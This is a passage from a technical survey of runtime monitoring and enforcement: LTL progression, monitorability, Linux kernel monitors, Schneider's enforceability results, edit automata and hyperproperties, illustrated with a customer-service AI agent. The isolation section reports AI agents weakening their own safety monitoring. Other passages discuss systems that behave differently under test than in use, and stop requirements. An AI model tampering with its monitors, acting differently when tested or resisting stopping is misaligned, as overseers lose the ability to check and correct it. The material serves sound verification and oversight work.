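A monitor can also use *formula progression* instead of an automaton. Progression takes the current formula and one step of the trace, and returns a new formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000) used it in planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. One of their formulas for a robot that stacks blocks forbids it to take apart a tower that already matches the goal. If progression reduces the formula to "false", the planner discards every plan that begins with the actions tried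 so far.

The rules follow the one-step expansions of the operators. Let φ′ stand for the result of progressing φ through the current step.

| Formula | After one step it becomes |
|---|---|
| q | true if q holds at this step, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬φ′ |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ′ ∧ ψ′ |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |
| φ W ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ W ψ)) |

Bacchus and Kabanza proved that a trace satisfies a formula at one step exactly when it satisfies the progressed formula at the next. The progression rules do not cover past operators, so the verification rule must be written as the equivalent (¬a) W v. After simplification, the two customer-service rules progress through the trace {r}, {v}, {a}, {p} as follows.

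| Step | True propositions | What remains of (¬a) W v | What remains of G(r → F p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | (¬a) W v | F p ∧ G(r → F p) |
| 1 | v | true | F p ∧ G(r → F p) |
| 2 | a | true | F p ∧ G(r → F p) |
| 3 | p | true | G(r → F p) |

At step 0, v is false and ¬a is true, so the verification rule becomes false ∨ (true ∧ ((¬a) W v)), which simplifies to the original formula. At step 1, v is true, so the whole disjunction is true. The monitor can stop with the verdict "satisfied", because one verification permits all later reading. If the agent had read the account at step 1 instead, both halves of the disjunction would be false and the verdict would be "violated".

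The refund rule never becomes "true" or "false", but an operator can still tell from what remains of the formula whether a request is open, because the extra F p appears when a request is made and disappears when it is answered.

*Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013) notes that rewriting a formula by progression takes more work at run time than following a ready-made automaton, but lets the operator change the formula during the run. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, warn that the formula may grow with the number of steps. For instance, three open requests leave F p ∧ F p ∧ F p unless the program merges duplicates. Bauer and Falcone say that simple rules like merging duplicates usually prevent this growth. They also use the rewritten formulas as messages between components. In a car, the sensors for speed, seat pressure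 and seat belts may belong to different components. A monitor that cannot evaluate part of a formula from its own sensors sends what remains to another component, which avoids transmitting every sensor reading to a central monitor.

Progression can also miss violations. The rule G(c → G ¬p) forbids the agent to settle anything after the conversation closes. After {r}, {c}, what remains of the two rules contains F p ∧ G ¬p. No trace satisfies this, so the prefix is bad. An automaton-based monitor reports the violation at once, because the state it reaches fails the check in step 3. Progression leaves F p ∧ G ¬p unchanged while the agent stays silent. Bacchus and Kabanza accepted this limitation for speed. For formulas without quantifiers, a progression step takes time linear in the length of the formula, whereas recognising every contradiction is PSPACE-complete. Bauer and Falcone's statement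 that any remainder other than "true" or "false" means an inconclusive prefix holds only if the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false.

Progression can give different results for equivalent formulas. G(q ∨ F false) is equivalent to G q, because F false can never hold. When q fails, progression turns G q into "false", but the longer formula becomes a remainder that contains F false and never simplifies further. A monitor based on good and bad prefixes gives both formulas the same verdict. Bauer and colleagues concede that such a verdict may be harder to explain to a user when the violation is not apparent from the formula's parts.

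### Monitorability

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix *ugly* if no finite extension of it is good or bad. The monitor can stop after an ugly prefix, since its output will always remain "inconclusive". Following a 2006 definition by Pnueli and Zaks, they call a formula *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefix, which means that a definite verdict always remains possible.

Every safety property is monitorable. So is every co-safety property, meaning one where each satisfying trace has a good prefix. Co-safety properties form the guarantee class in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy. F p, "the agent answers at least once", is both a co-safety property and a liveness property, and the first answer confirms it permanently. Monitors are therefore suited to some liveness properties too, contrary to the common belief that they are suited only to safety properties. For G F p and the refund rule, however,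 every prefix is ugly, including the empty one.

Some monitorable formulas are neither safety nor co-safety properties. Bauer and colleagues prove this with a formula that, in fresh letters, is

((x ∨ y) U z) ∨ G x

Suppose x means the agent is looking things up, y that it is drafting a contract, and z that a supervisor approves. The formula then requires the agent to look things up or draft until the supervisor approves, or to look things up forever. While the formula is undecided, an approval produces a good prefix and a step with none of the three produces a bad one, so a definite verdict always remains possible. But an agent that looks things up forever satisfies the formula without producing a good prefix, so the formula is not a co-safety property. An agent that drafts forever violates it without producing a bad prefix, so it is not a safety property either. On both traces the monitor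 outputs "inconclusive" forever.

Monitorability thus guarantees only that a verdict stays possible. A monitor reaches a verdict on every trace exactly when the formula expresses both a safety and a co-safety property. One example is p ∨ X p ∨ X X p, which means "the agent answers within the first three steps".

In another respect the definition is too strict. Joining the agent's two rules with "and" gives a formula that is not monitorable, because only the refund rule remains after {v}, which makes {v} an ugly prefix. A monitor for the combined formula would still catch an agent that reads an account before verifying the customer. None of the 54 formulas with useful monitors in the experiment had an ugly prefix, but an operator who combines all of a company's rules into one formula could easily write one that does. Monitoring each rule separately avoids this problem, although it can miss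 conflicts between the rules.

### Getting a verdict on the refund rule

A monitor never reaches a verdict on nearly half of the surveyed formulas. Several proposals change the semantics, the formula or the information available to the monitor so that it can reach one.

If the run has ended, a monitor can evaluate the formula on the finite trace alone. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines this version of the logic, called LTLf. F φ now means that φ holds at some step up to the last one, and G φ that it holds at every step up to the last one. X φ requires a next step, so at the last step it is false for every φ. The refund rule still requires the agent to answer every request, but now by the end of the log, which makes the rule decidable.

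Other formulas change their meaning in LTLf. G F p requires p to hold at or after every step. Since nothing follows the last step, the formula reduces to "p is true at the last step". F G p reduces to the same condition. The rule with a two-step deadline, G(r → (p ∨ X p ∨ X X p)), is false if a customer makes a request at the last step and p does not hold there, although the agent still had two steps left. Whoever uses LTLf also has to decide when a run is over, and a customer may return the next day. De Giacomo and Vardi were more concerned with LTLf's limited expressiveness. They extended it with regular expressions, which can express, for example, that a trace has an even number of steps. The extension does not increase the worst-case complexity of checking whether a formula is satisfiable.

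Evaluating every prefix as if the run ended there violates impartiality, because the verdict on the refund rule would change with each request and each answer. Four-valued semantics marks such verdicts as provisional. In the version called RV-LTL, the three-valued monitor runs in parallel with a second one that evaluates the trace as if it had just ended. When the first is inconclusive, the second determines whether the output is "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated". "Presumably" does not express a probability. One second after a request, the refund rule is presumably violated even if the agent has answered every earlier customer promptly.

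Robust LTL (rLTL) distinguishes degrees of violation, and *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) adapts it to finite prefixes. For a rule G s, "the drone is always stable", the truth value has four bits, which record whether the drone is stable always, always from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once. The monitor outputs 0 or 1 for each bit, or ? if the prefix doesn't determine it. Before take-off the output is ????. If the take-off is shaky, it changes to 0???, and once the drone has stabilised, to 0??1. An ordinary LTL monitor would report only a violation at the first wobble. The two middle bits always remain ?, because no finite flight determines whether the drone is stable from some point on or infinitely often.

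Mascle and colleagues report that all the formulas from the earlier experiment are monitorable under the robust semantics, including those that are not monitorable in ordinary LTL. But their definition of monitorable is weaker, requiring only that after every prefix at least one bit is already definite or could still become so. For G F s, the last bit becomes 1 once s has been true, and the monitor never determines any other bit. Robust monitoring is also not always more informative, since they give a formula that is monitorable in ordinary LTL but not in the robust version. In the robust version, a formula can also be monitorable while its negation is not. The monitor construction is doubly exponential, as for ordinary LTL.

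Adding a deadline to the refund rule makes it a safety property without changing the semantics. But somebody has to choose the deadline, and a late answer counts as a violation even if the customer would have accepted it. Bauer and colleagues also construct monitors for a timed logic, TLTL, in which deadlines refer to clock time instead of steps.

The next table compares the verdicts on the refund rule after three prefixes. The last row uses the rule with a three-step deadline, G(r → (p ∨ X p ∨ X X p ∨ X X X p)).

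| Approach | {r} | {r}, {v}, {a}, {p} | {r}, ∅, ∅, ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three verdicts | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| LTLf, if the run ends here | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Four verdicts | presumably violated | presumably satisfied | presumably violated |
| Robust LTL | ???? | ???1 | ???1 |
| Three-step deadline | inconclusive | inconclusive | violated |

Robust LTL does not distinguish the agent that answered from the one that stayed silent. For this rule, the last bit depends only on whether some step so far either had no request or had an answer at that step or later, and both prefixes contain such a step. Only the deadline gives a final verdict while the run continues.

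The remaining proposals add information about the system. In the predictive semantics that Leucker describes, the monitor also has a model that includes everything the program can do, and it considers only the continuations that the model allows. If, in the model, the payment software never settles a request after the conversation closes, then {r}, {c} violates the refund rule without any additional rule about closing. A fourth verdict covers runs that the model does not allow, which mean that the model is wrong. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) defend such assumptions on the ground that one almost always knows something about the system, for example from models made during its design. A verdict that depends on a model is only as reliable as that model, and nobody has a complete model of a language model's behaviour.

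Mascle and colleagues describe work by Ezio Bartocci and colleagues, who estimate how likely satisfaction and violation are by comparing the fewest further steps each would take. The result is one of five verdicts, including "presumably satisfying" and "presumably violating". Step count is a crude substitute for probability, because an agent may be very unlikely to take the shortest path to either outcome.

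### Monitors in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel includes LTL monitors that people can switch on in running machines. They read events from tracepoints, which are places in the kernel's code that can record what is happening. According to the kernel documentation's *Linear temporal logic* page, developers originally had to specify each monitor as a deterministic automaton, which was complicated and error-prone for some requirements. Nam Cao therefore proposed LTL as a second specification language in March 2025.

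Alden (2025), in *Extending run-time verification for the kernel*, illustrates the difference with a rule that a task must release a lock before it exits:

always (ACQUIRE imply ((not EXIT) until RELEASE))

A tool translates this line into C code for a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with five states. When Alden converted the automaton into a deterministic one by hand, even this short rule produced a diagram that would be painful to draw from scratch. The kernel runs the nondeterministic automaton without converting it. It keeps one bit per state to record whether the automaton could currently be in that state, and updates the bits at every event. If no possible state remains, the task has violated the rule. Alden also cites a 2019 measurement of the older deterministic monitors, in which updating the automaton took less time than writing the events to a file.

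The monitor for the lock rule detects a task that exits while it holds the lock, but not a task that holds the lock forever, because no finite prefix can show that the task will never release it. The documentation's examples include "always (RAIN imply eventually not RAIN)", meaning that all rain eventually stops. This is a correct LTL formula, but a monitor for it could never report anything.

The monitors in use detect design flaws in real-time applications, programs that must respond within a fixed time. *Real-time application monitors* (Cao) describes two. The first applies the rule "always (RT imply not PAGEFAULT)", under which a real-time task must never wait while the kernel fetches or copies a page of memory. The second requires a real-time task to sleep only for approved reasons and to wake only on a suitable event, such as a signal from a task of equal or higher priority. A violation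 of either rule occurs at an identifiable step.

Both monitors can still give misleading results, even though the automaton works correctly in each case. A monitor examines only the run that took place, so a test may produce no page faults simply because memory happened to be available. Cao recommends running the system short of memory to make hidden faults appear. The sleep monitor can raise false alarms because its propositions describe events too coarsely. It can classify a wake-up as unsafe because a low-priority task caused it, although the kernel's locking code makes the wake-up harmless. The rule therefore contains a list of exceptions.

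Cao later found that reporting a violation as early as possible made the report less useful. The sleep monitor detected the violation at the wake-up, so the error message showed the code of the task that did the waking. A July 2026 change to the Linux kernel (2026) was meant to make the message more informative. In the newer Linux kernel documentation, the rule refers to when the sleeping task resumes, so the report comes slightly later but shows the task that slept. A separate monitor covers the task that did the waking. The kernel can be set to write violations to a log or to panic, which stops the whole machine.

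## What a monitor can enforce

The Linux kernel's monitors detect a violation only after it has happened, and even a kernel panic does not undo it. Runtime enforcement aims to prevent violations. An enforcer intercepts each action before it takes place and either allows or blocks it. For the customer-service agent, the enforcer could be a small program that receives every request the agent sends to the database. Gates that check a language-model agent's tool calls work this way.

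### Schneider's argument

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which requirements an enforcer can guarantee if it watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems are enforcers of this kind. His executions can be finite or infinite, since a program may stop. Let P̂ be the test that the enforcer applies to an execution, τ a finite execution, and σ any execution. The argument has three premises:

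1. *The enforcer observes a single run.* It has to test each execution by itself, so a program meets the requirement exactly when P̂ is true of every one of its executions. This excludes requirements that compare executions with one another, such as some bans on leaking information.
2. *The enforcer has no information about the future.* Suppose τ is unacceptable as it stands but would become acceptable if the program continued in the right way. The program might stop at τ, so the enforcer has to reject τ, and then no continuation ever takes place. In symbols, ¬P̂(τ) → ∀σ ¬P̂(τσ).
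3. *The enforcer can only halt the program, and it must do so after finitely many steps.* If σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of σ, then ¬P̂(σ) → ∃i ¬P̂(σ[..i]).

The third premise implies that every execution that violates the requirement has a rejected prefix. The second implies that no continuation of that prefix satisfies the requirement. Every violating execution therefore has a bad prefix, which makes the requirement a safety property. Enforcers of this kind can therefore enforce only safety properties.

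The refund rule G(r → F p) shows why liveness is hard to enforce. After {r}, the customer has no answer yet. If the enforcer halts the agent, the customer never gets one, and if it lets the agent continue, the agent may still never answer. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has received payment. An enforcer can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

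### Security automata

Schneider specified enforceable rules with *security automata*, which are Büchi automata for safety properties. The enforcer runs the automaton alongside the program and gives the automaton each step the program is about to take. The enforcer allows the step if the automaton has a transition for it and halts the program otherwise.

For the verification rule G(a → O v), the enforcer runs the two-state automaton that Alpern and Schneider's procedure gives for the equivalent formula (¬a) W v. The initial state has no transition for a read without verification. Once the agent has verified the customer, the automaton enters a second state that allows every step. If the agent starts with {r} and then attempts {a}, the automaton is still in its initial state and has no transition for {a}, so the enforcer halts the agent before the database returns any data.

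Schneider's first example is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The policy's automaton starts in a state that allows everything, and reading a file moves it to a second state that has no transition for sending. A company could use such a rule to keep an agent from passing on what it has read.

Schneider also considered a less drastic response than halting a program at its first forbidden attempt, which is to notify the program so that it can choose another step. This always works for the verification rule, because the agent can verify the customer instead. It does not work for every safety property, because sometimes the only acceptable next step is one that the program fails to take.

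### Why the result is only an upper bound

Schneider proved that such an enforcer can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce all of them, and later work narrowed the class of enforceable properties in two ways.

The first restriction is that an algorithm must be able to evaluate P̂ on every finite execution. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) credits this condition to Mahesh Viswanathan. The condition is necessary because the paper's enforcer can read the program's code. Without it, an enforcer could reject, at the first step, every program that might run forever. It would then enforce termination, a liveness property, but no algorithm can identify all such programs. The properties that meet the condition are called *co-recursively enumerable*. For these, an algorithm that searches a program's possible executions eventually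 finds any violation, but may search forever if there is none. Safety properties written in LTL always meet the condition, because a finite-state automaton can evaluate P̂.

The second restriction is that an enforcer's own interventions must not break the rule it enforces. Hamlen and colleagues pointed out that an enforcer that can only halt programs cannot enforce the rule "the program must do X before it terminates", because halting may itself break the rule. If a company requires its agent to write a summary before every conversation ends, halting the agent before it has written the summary violates that requirement.

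An intervention can also come too late. In another of their examples, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program that signals it has finished should never use the resource again. An enforcer can detect a false signal when the program next uses the resource, but by then the service may have lent it to another program.

Other mechanisms can do more because they do not meet Schneider's premises. Hamlen and colleagues describe a directory with a secret file and require that an untrusted program behave exactly as it would if the file did not exist. An enforcer that observes one run cannot determine how the program would have behaved without the file. A tool that rewrites the program before it starts can remove the file from every directory listing the program receives, without determining whether the program would have reacted to it. An enforcer computed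 from a model of the environment, such as a shield in reinforcement learning, does not meet the second premise because it can take possible futures into account.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, dropped the assumption that an enforcer can only halt the program. Their *edit automata* can suppress the program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. They call an enforcer *sound* if the actions it lets through always satisfy the requirement, and *transparent* if it preserves every run that already satisfies it. An enforcer that blocks everything is sound for any requirement that an empty run satisfies, but it is rarely transparent.

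An edit automaton gets most of its power from holding back a program's actions while the program continues as if the actions had succeeded. It releases the stored actions once they form an acceptable sequence.

Suppose the company records every refund as two ledger entries, a debit to its own account followed by a credit of the same amount to the customer. The ledger must contain only complete pairs. This rule is not a safety property, because the matching credit can repair the violation caused by a debit alone. It is not a liveness property either, because nothing can repair a ledger that begins with a credit. The enforcer handles the agent's entries as follows:

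| The agent attempts | Actions held back | Ledger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Debit €40 | Debit €40 | Empty |
| Credit €40 | None | Debit €40, credit €40 |
| Debit €15 | Debit €15 | Debit €40, credit €40 |
| Nothing more | Debit €15 | Debit €40, credit €40 |

Suppose a refund begins with a debit, and the agent must either finish the refund or leave the ledger unchanged. An enforcer that can only halt the agent has no good response to the debit. If it lets the debit through, the agent may stop and leave half a refund in the ledger. If it halts the agent, nobody ever receives a refund. An enforcer that can also hold back actions can keep the debit out of the ledger until the agent finishes the refund. Databases use the same technique for transactions.

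Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every *infinite renewal property* if the empty run is acceptable and an algorithm can decide whether any finite run is acceptable. In a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. Manna and Pnueli's recurrence class follows the same pattern. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

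The refund rule is also a renewal property if a finite run counts as acceptable whenever no request is open. An edit automaton could enforce it by holding back each request, and everything after it, until the agent answers. If the agent never answers, the output omits the request and so satisfies the rule. But the customer is still waiting, because removing the request from the output does not undo it. The proof applies only where the enforcer controls the actions it suppresses.

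The result also depends on how the rule counts answers. If each request needs its own answer, requests can overlap so that at least one is always open. The agent may then eventually answer every request even though no prefix that includes the first request is acceptable. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that opens and closes several resources. The requirement that it eventually close each one is a liveness property but not a renewal property.

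Holding actions back fails when the program needs the result of one action to choose the next. Suppose the agent may read an account only if it afterwards records a reason based on what it found. An edit automaton would have to hold back the read until the agent recorded the reason. But the agent needs the data to write the reason, and the enforcer can supply the data only by carrying out the read, after which it cannot take the data back.

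Ligatti and colleagues acknowledged that an enforcer cannot pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it, and then decide that the e-mail should not be sent. They added that delaying some actions changes their effect, and that an enforcer may be unable to insert an action that requires a secret key. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, call this kind of buffering "unrealistic" and note that later research dropped it.

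*A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) proposes a model in which enforcers handle both actions and the results that actions return. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that enforcers that must return a result for every action can enforce more than the safety properties, including some nontrivial liveness properties.

### Deadlines and the clock

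An enforcer may also have too little control to enforce a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into *controllable* ones, which the enforcer can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it cannot. A clock tick is only observable, and for most enforcers so is an administrator's decision to give a user new permissions.

Basin and colleagues proved that a Schneider-style enforcer can enforce a requirement exactly when three conditions hold. The empty run must be acceptable. An algorithm must be able to decide which finite runs can still lead to an acceptable one. Whenever a run violates the requirement, the step that first makes the violation irreparable must be a controllable action.

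A monitor can enforce some rules that involve time but not others. For example, one rule forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can enforce the rule by counting clock ticks and blocking logins until enough have passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. This is also a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it, because the violation is completed by a clock tick, which the monitor can't prevent.

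The same reasoning applies to legal duties to report an incident within 72 hours. Suppose a clock ticks once an hour:

1. An incident followed by 73 ticks without a report is a bad prefix, so the duty is a safety property.
2. After 72 ticks, the developer has not yet broken the rule and can still report before the next tick.
3. If no report arrives, the next event is the 73rd tick. The enforcer can block neither the tick nor the silence, so the violation occurs.

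Switching off the developer's systems earlier would not help, because the deadline would still pass without a report. Blocking actions can still put pressure on the developer. For example, an enforcer that controls releases can apply the rule "release no new model while a report is overdue", which resembles the login rule. This rule does not guarantee that a report ever arrives.

Schneider had already noticed the problem in 2000, with a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. He observed that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead, because a halted program takes no more steps. In his model, halting the agent in time therefore enforces the three-step deadline for refunds, but the customer still gets no answer.

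An algorithm can determine in advance whether a monitor can enforce a rule by blocking actions. If the rule is given as a deterministic automaton, the algorithm looks for a reachable state in which an action that the monitor can observe but not block leads to rejection. Basin and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL formulas, and it is EXPSPACE-complete for formulas with time limits on the operators. In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2015) replaced the division into blockable and only observable actions with a lattice of levels of control.

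### Enforcers that act on their own

An enforcer can meet a deadline if it can perform the required action itself. *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) studied enforcers that can cause some actions and suppress others. Hublet and colleagues' *proactive* enforcers can also issue commands when the system does nothing, as they must when a deadline is about to pass.

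One example rule requires every event A(x) to be followed by B(x) within 30 time units. The enforcer can only observe A, but it can cause B. In the example trace, A(1) happens at time 0 and nothing else happens until time 50. The enforcer stores the obligation to bring about B(1) and checks it at every tick. From time 0 to 29 it issues no command, because the system could still produce B(1) by itself. At time 30 it causes B(1). The EnfGuard tool enforced the rules in six benchmarks at maximum rates of 1,000 to 10,000 events per second.

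This approach suits the stolen bank card. If the enforcer has access to the card system, it can block the card when the agent has not done so by the deadline. But if the enforcer waits until the deadline to avoid interfering with an agent that would have acted in time, the thief has until then to use the card.

The rule G(k → F b) sets no deadline, so there is no last moment at which the enforcer must act. Suppose it blocks the card after an hour without a block. The agent might have blocked the card a minute later, in which case the run would have satisfied the rule anyway and the enforcer has changed a correct run. An enforcer that can neither hold actions back nor predict the future therefore cannot be both sound and transparent for this rule. The company would probably accept the loss of transparency, since an early block protects the customer.

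Having an enforcer trigger an action is useful only if the action achieves its purpose without the agent's judgement. An enforcer could meet a deadline for answering refund requests by refusing every request still open. It could also send a regulator a form shortly before the 72-hour deadline, but somebody would still have to find out what had happened and fill in the form accurately.

### The assumption of an untampered monitor

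All these results assume that the monitored system cannot bypass or alter its enforcer. Schneider divided this assumption into two parts. The automaton's input must correspond to what the program does, and the program must not be able to change the automaton's state or transitions.

The first part requires a complete list of the ways an action can happen. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of "send" must cover them all. Similarly, the verification rule does not protect an account if the agent can find the same data in an old log that the enforcer does not watch. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) makes developers responsible for ensuring that a system's actions report the right events.

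The second part requires isolation. A program between the agent and the database can record whether the agent has verified the customer, but it must keep that record where the agent cannot change it. Schneider and Úlfar Erlingsson built prototypes that do this without separate hardware by inserting the automaton into the program's own code and keeping its state in variables that only the inserted code can access. Isolation is a practical concern for AI agents with broad access to the computers they run on. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

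## Requirements that concern many traces at once

Schneider's enforcer observes a single run, so his analysis left out requirements that compare runs. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives the example of an autonomous system that should reach a certain state by the shortest path. One trace is enough to determine whether the system reached the state, but checking whether a shorter path existed requires comparing that trace with the system's other traces. No set of acceptable traces captures such a requirement, so it is not a property in the sense used so far, and therefore neither a safety nor a liveness property.

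### Hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set T of all its traces. A property P is a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies P if every trace in T belongs to P. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of sets of traces, each representing an acceptable system, and the system satisfies H if T is a member of H.

Removing traces from a system can never break a property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Suppose a program nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit has fewer traces but reveals the secret.

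Safety and liveness extend to requirements on sets of traces if we replace single prefixes with finite sets of prefixes. For such a set M and a set of traces T, M ≤ T means that every prefix in M begins some trace in T. T may also contain traces that nobody has observed yet.

H is hypersafety if and only if ∀T [T ∉ H → ∃M (M ≤ T ∧ ∀T′ (M ≤ T′ → T′ ∉ H))]

H is hyperliveness if and only if ∀M ∃T (M ≤ T ∧ T ∈ H)

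The set M in the definition of hypersafety corresponds to a bad prefix. If M never needs more than k members, H is *k-safety*, and ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1. Clarkson and Schneider proved that every hyperproperty is the intersection of one that is hypersafety and one that is hyperliveness, extending Alpern and Schneider's earlier result that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

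Their model case is *non-interference*, Goguen and Meseguer's secrecy requirement that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. The customer-service agent's replies to one customer, for example, must not depend on another customer's account data. The reply "your refund will take five days" looks harmless by itself. It leaks information only if the agent would have replied differently had the other customer's data been different, and establishing this requires a second trace.

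Versions of non-interference fall into different classes. *Observational determinism* requires that if two traces start out looking alike to the low user, they continue to look alike. Two prefixes that start alike and then diverge are enough to violate it, so it is a 2-safety property. *Generalised non-interference* allows for random variation and requires that for any two traces there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. It is a hyperliveness property, since a missing third trace could always be added later.

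Neither observational determinism nor generalised non-interference suits a language model that samples its replies at random. The first would treat a random difference in wording as a leak, and the second would accept a reply that is common with one secret and extremely rare with another. *Probabilistic non-interference* instead requires the public events to have the same probabilities whatever the secret.

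### Equal treatment, tests and error rates

| Requirement | Traces needed to refute it | Can a finite observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision | Two | Yes |
| The system behaves the same under test as in use | Two | Yes |
| The error rate over all runs is below 5% | No finite number is enough | No, except with some probability of being wrong |

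For the first requirement, let each trace record one application, and let d mean that the system approves it. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, write such rules in HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. Adapted to applicants, one of their formulas becomes

∀π ∀π′ (d_π ↔ d_π′) W (I_π ≠ I_π′)

Here d_π means that d holds on trace π, and I stands for the relevant inputs, which are all inputs except the protected attribute. The formula requires the decisions on any two traces to agree until the relevant inputs differ, or forever if those inputs never differ. One approval and one rejection with the same relevant inputs violate the formula.

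Real applicants rarely match so exactly, so a tester would usually submit one application twice with only the attribute changed. If the system decides partly at random, the two decisions may differ even with the attribute left alone, so the system can violate the formula without discriminating. A similar comparison is missing from automated fact-checking. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) found that fact-checking systems generally keep no record of whether they would judge a reworded claim the same way.

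The requirement about tests has the same form, with "this is a test" in place of the protected attribute, so it is non-interference with the test as the secret. Two matched traces can refute it, but matching them is harder than for applicants. A model can adapt to a test only if something in its input reveals the test, so the two inputs cannot be identical, and somebody has to decide which differences are irrelevant. A weaker version requires only that for every trace under test, some trace in use shows the same behaviour. This is hyperliveness, because even if the system has behaved well in a thousand tests and badly in every real conversation so far, later conversations could still match the tests.

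A limit on the error rate resembles a limit on the mean response time over all executions, which Clarkson and Schneider classify as hyperliveness. If the agent makes errors in 50 of its first 100 conversations, another 901 without errors bring the rate to 50 in 1,001, just under 5%. A company could instead require at most four errors in the first 100 conversations. If one log covers all 100, this rule is a safety property, and the fifth error violates it. But it is a different requirement, because a system with independent errors and a true rate of 4% would fail it about 37% of the time.

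### What can happen and what does happen

Consider two requirements on stopping an AI system:

- When told to stop, the system stops at the next step.
- From every state, the system can still be stopped.

If t means that the operator orders a stop and s means that the system has stopped, the requirement to obey is G(t → X s), a safety property. The requirement that stopping remain possible concerns more than one trace, because some continuation from each state must lead to a stop, even if the actual run never takes it.

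Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" Is Sometimes "Not Never"*, traced this difference to two views of time. In *linear time*, only one future will actually occur and every statement is about that future, so "sometime" and "not never" are equivalent. In *branching time*, all possible futures are equally real, so "not never" means that the event happens in at least one of them, while "sometime" means that it happens in all of them.

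Lamport proved that no linear-time formula can express possibility. His proof, adapted to stopping, uses two systems. System A, once running, runs forever. System B has all the traces of A and one more, on which it stops, so only B can be stopped from the running state. A linear-time formula holds for a system if it holds on every trace, so every formula that holds for B also holds for A. No formula can therefore express that a running system can be stopped, because it would have to hold for B and not for A.

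Conversely, the branching-time logic that Lamport considered cannot express F G q ("from some step on, always q") or strong fairness. He recommended linear time for concurrent programs, where only one of the possible executions occurs, and branching time for nondeterministic algorithms, which succeed if any possible execution succeeds.

An operator needs both requirements on stopping. A system whose stop button nobody can reach satisfies G(t → X s), because t never occurs. A system that ignores its operator but might halt by itself satisfies the possibility claim, if "can be stopped" means only that a stopped state is reachable. Logs cannot refute that claim, since they record only the continuations that occurred. Clarkson and Schneider classify a similar claim, that some trace terminates from every initial state, as hyperliveness. Checking the possibility claim requires a model of the system.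 A stop drill can confirm it, but only for the state in which the drill takes place.

TLA+, Lamport's specification language, has the same limits as LTL. Wayne (2026) explains in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+ can check only what must be true of every individual behaviour, its term for a trace. This excludes possibility claims, such as the claim that a game is winnable. It also excludes statistical requirements and comparisons between behaviours, such as the rule that a phone never uses more power in energy-saving mode than in normal mode. Refuting that rule requires two behaviours that are identical except for the mode. Wayne was responding to the many people who concluded that formal methods would make AI-written software reliable after Boris Cherny, the inventor of the coding tool Claude Code, mentioned in September 2026 that Anthropic's model Opus had used TLA+ to find concurrency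 bugs.

### Comparing traces with a monitor

Wayne mentions a workaround called *self-composition*, which involves specifying two copies of the system running together. Clarkson and Schneider proved that, for every k-safety hyperproperty, a system satisfies the hyperproperty exactly when k copies of it, treated as one system, satisfy a certain safety property. To check equal treatment, a tester would run two copies of the decision system on applications that differ only in the protected attribute. An ordinary monitor can then check G(d₁ ↔ d₂) on the combined trace, where d₁ and d₂ are the two approvals.

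Self-composition does not cover hypersafety requirements that are not k-safety for any k, such as a rule that a system never reveals all the shares of a secret, however many shares there are. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that the method suits formulas that contain only "for all traces". Generalised non-interference also contains "there is a trace", and a fixed number of copies of the system does not provide that trace.

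If nobody can run the system twice, a monitor has to compare traces as they arrive. Finkbeiner and colleagues found that when the number of traces is unlimited, most formulas that mix "for all" with "there is" are not monitorable. A new trace can provide a match that an earlier trace lacked, or lack a match itself, so no verdict is final. Fixing the number of traces in advance removes this problem. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) constructs monitors for every hypersafety property and for some formulas with mixed quantifiers, assuming that no traces are added later.

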